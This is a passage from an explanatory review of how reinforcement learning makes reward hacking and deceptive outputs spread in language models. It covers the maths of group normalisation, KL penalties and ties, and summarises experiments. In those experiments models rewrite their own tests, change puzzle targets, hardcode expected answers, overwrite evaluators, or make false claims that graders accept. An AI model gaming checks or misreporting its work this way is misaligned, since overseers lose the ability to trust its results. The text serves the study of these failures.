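Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the scores, makes the false claim spread faster at first, because σ is small when nearly all the scores are 0. When 1% of reports make the claim, σ is about 0.1, so dividing by it makes the update toward the claim about 10 times larger. When 0.1% do, σ is about 0.032 and the update is about 32 times larger.

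This boost is smaller in small groups. In a group of eight, dividing by σ can at most triple the push. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, deception takes about 44 time units to become common when starting at 1%, and 387 when starting at 0.1%. The boost also shrinks if honest scores vary. For example, if honest attempts succeed half the time, σ is about 0.5 however rare the deception is.

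*Beam Model Technical Report* predicts changes in behaviour with an equation of the same type and compares its predictions with the outcomes of 318 training runs.

### Outputs that training never samples

If *p* is zero, the law gives no growth, however large the reward gap. Rad and colleagues call this a support barrier, meaning that reinforcement learning can make existing outputs more or less common but can't raise an output's probability from zero. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is how many outputs are sampled during training.

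Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models on programming problems, with an average of about 59,000 outputs per run. At a constant rate of one in a thousand, a deceptive output would appear about 59 times in a run of that length. At one in a million, it would have only a 6% chance of appearing at all, and the grader can't reward it until it appears.

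Training can make an output more likely even if it was never sampled, by rewarding similar outputs. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that estimates how much a reward for cheating on one problem increases cheating on the others. For the problem with the strongest estimated effect, an example program returned memorised answers for three inputs and 0 for everything else.

In most of the runs, the model could cheat by writing its own version of the function that runs the tests, much as in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the outputs involved cheating. A model with a higher starting rate of cheating sometimes reached onset later than one with a lower rate. Onset also depended partly on chance. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more runs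 with identical settings, the average error was 23.5%.

A run can also end before the onset. For any run that never reached it, Deng and colleagues recorded the last step as the onset. When the learning rate was less than half the usual rate, the predicted and observed onsets matched exactly, which suggests that nearly all of those runs ended before the onset.

Sampling more outputs per problem made the cheating start earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the greater chance of finding a rare cheat. That can't be the whole explanation, because each update also averages over the extra outputs, so without normalisation the average push towards the cheat would hardly change. With normalisation, the average push is about p√(G − 1), where p is the probability that an output is the cheat and G is the number of outputs per problem. Going from 16 outputs to 64 therefore roughly doubles the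 push.

The order of the problems also affected when the onset came. Starting with the easiest problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders, possibly because it left the hard ones for late in training, when few honest solutions were available to compete with cheating. Four orders chosen using the simulator delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones, though such a delay helps only if the trainer stops training before the onset.

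Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* gives an example in which failing earns 0, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average and cheating always earns 1. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to make honest attempts and later switches to cheating. By the two-output law, a cheat with a 1% share needs about 541 time units to become as common as an honest solution that earns 0.8, so a run that stopped after 300 would seem to have gone well.

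### When accepted errors compete with right outputs

On tasks the model can sometimes do, a deceptive output that fools the grader often earns the same reward as a correct one. Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which wrong outputs the grader accepts become a larger share of all accepted outputs. They assume the grader never rejects a correct output and training follows the exact average update.

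Outputs then fall into three groups: right outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Let **u**_R, **u**_E and **u**_N be the directions in parameter space that raise the logarithm of each group's total probability fastest. Let *s* be the share of accepted outputs that are errors. The average update points in the direction

(**u**_R − **u**_N) + s(**u**_E − **u**_R)

Accepted errors gain on right outputs if this direction has a positive dot product with **u**_E − **u**_R, which means when

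(**u**_E − **u**_R)·(**u**_R − **u**_N) + s|**u**_E − **u**_R|² > 0

The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. It grows with *s*, because more of the update comes from rewarding errors when errors make up a larger share of the accepted outputs. An increase in that share therefore contributes to further increases, as long as the directions stay the same.

The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", can be positive or negative. It is positive if learning to produce right outputs instead of rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right outputs. For instance, the database assistant might learn from successful fixes to end with a confident summary, which could help its false claims even more than its true ones. If it instead learns to restart the server and read the result, the term is probably negative, because doing so produces more working fixes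 and fewer false claims.

In the simplest case, each group has its own logit. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2s, so the condition is s > 1/2. Accepted errors therefore take over if they start as the majority of accepted outputs, and their share shrinks if they start as a minority.

Shared parameters can move that threshold. In one of Moya and colleagues' small simulations, errors started at 30% of accepted outputs and still gained share, while correct outputs became more common at first, then rarer. Correct outputs declined throughout when errors started at 50%, and kept increasing when errors started at 10%. In the digit-replacement experiment described earlier, GRPO without audits raised the share of errors among accepted outputs from 56% to 98%.

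The condition applies only to the model's current state. The three directions change during training, so accepted errors can gain share at one stage and lose it at another.

### What a KL penalty does to a tie

When deception earns D more reward than honesty, a KL penalty with coefficient β limits the growth in its odds to a factor of e^(D/β). This protects best against deceptions that start out rare. With D = 1 and a heavy β of 0.5, a false claim that starts in 0.1% of outputs ends in 0.7%. It stays below 50% only if β is more than about 0.145. Group normalisation also weakens this protection. In large groups, the same false claim would reach about 17% with a β of 0.5.

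Ties work differently, as when right and wrong programs both passed Zhang's leaky tests. Li and colleagues restate a known result: under the best policy with a KL penalty, two outputs with the same reward keep their starting ratio of probabilities, however strong the penalty (β) is. Suppose the assistant produces a working fix in 8% of its attempts, a fake one that passes the grader in 2%, and a rejected output in the other 90%. Accepted outputs score 1 and rejected ones score 0. With β = 0.5, working fixes rise to 36% and fake ones to 9%. With a very light penalty, they approach 80% and 20%. The ratio is still four to one, but users see up to ten times as many fakes as before training.

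Plain policy gradient doesn't preserve the ratio of fakes to working fixes. With a separate logit for each output, the more common of two equally rewarded outputs gets a larger update, because the model samples it more often. By the time the grader accepts 90% of outputs, fakes have fallen from 20% of accepted outputs to about 3.5%. If fakes had started at 8% of all outputs and working fixes at 2%, fakes would have risen from 80% of accepted outputs to about 96.5%. A KL penalty can therefore keep the less common kind of accepted output, whether deceptive or correct, from losing its share to the more common kind.

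*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that this happens in general for mixtures of fixed behaviours. Behaviours that earn less than the highest reward vanish, and among those tied for the highest, the one that starts out more common keeps growing relative to the others. If tied behaviours start out equally common, chance determines which one becomes more common. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started from the same even split ended with very different mixes of behaviours, especially with small batches and a high learning rate.

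The share of errors over a whole dataset can rise even if the odds on every prompt stay the same. This happens when training raises acceptance most on prompts where most of the accepted outputs were already errors. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, this effect alone would have raised the overall share by 5.7 percentage points.

### Traces of cheating in earlier training

If the starting rate matters this much, a few examples of cheating in a model's earlier training could have a large effect. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with a number game. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target and return two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It can therefore rewrite the test to accept anything, or change the target to a number it can reach. Either way, the grader records a pass for a puzzle the model hasn't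 solved.

They first trained eight models with GRPO alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave those six examples to imitate before reinforcement learning. The examples came from about 16,000 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which they kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as a developer might. About 1.2% of these passed by cheating, although nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat.

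After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, the cheating rate rose to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and it exceeded 96% for both in the final evaluation. It stayed below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and near zero in Llama-3.1-8B. Khalifa and colleagues' own results don't support their claim that all the models learned to exploit the test. Gupta and Joshi count two of the six models as having learned to do so.

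Khalifa and colleagues checked that the cheating examples were responsible by removing them and repeating the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles by the end, more than in any other condition they tried. The examples also determined how the model cheated. With them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target.

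In another experiment, they fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating rose earlier when the examples included more cheats. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% cheating in all three cases, so the starting mixture affected only the speed, as the two-output law predicts for a positive gap. For the other two models, the mixture also affected the final level. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% cheating and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached roughly 45–52%.

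The proportion of cheats seems to matter more than the number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the larger dataset, even though that dataset contained roughly 190 cheating examples, compared with only 100 in the dataset where cheats made up 5%. The larger dataset also contained far more honest solutions, which may have protected the model by making it better at the game. Results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also suggest this. It cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, three times as often as after fine-tuning on examples that were 95% honest.

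Khalifa and colleagues don't report repeating any of these runs with different random seeds. Since onset varied so much between *SimHack* runs with identical settings, some of the differences between models may be luck. The gap between near zero and 96%, depending on whether the cheating examples were included, is probably too large to be luck.

The habit also carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, a language-model judge classified 3% of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed the visible tests as cheating before any of this training and 38% after it. Here the models took a shortcut that does pass the visible tests, writing the expected answers into the program instead of changing the test.

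### Runs in which deception faded

Penalties reduced cheating in the same game even when cheating still earned some reward. Khalifa and colleagues cut the reward for a detected cheat from 1 point to between 0.25 and 0.75, while a right solution earned 1 and a failed attempt earned 0. Cheating in the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. A cheat still earned more than an honest failure, but, as with bluffs, training discourages cheating once right solutions raise the average score above the reward for a cheat.

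Telling the model not to cheat also reduced cheating, but with a much worse side effect. With the stricter of two instructions, the share of puzzles the model solved fell to zero as well.

Two exploits described earlier faded without being penalized. One was giving the wrong answers that Li and colleagues' grader accepted on only one problem, and the other was using the phrase "let me verify" in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. In both cases the model could learn a right answer, and the exploit lost its advantage before it had spread far.

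Exploits that become rare during training can return. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. Attempts to cheat failed at first and became rarer, then increased again once they began to succeed. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its outputs and solving 1.2% of the problems.
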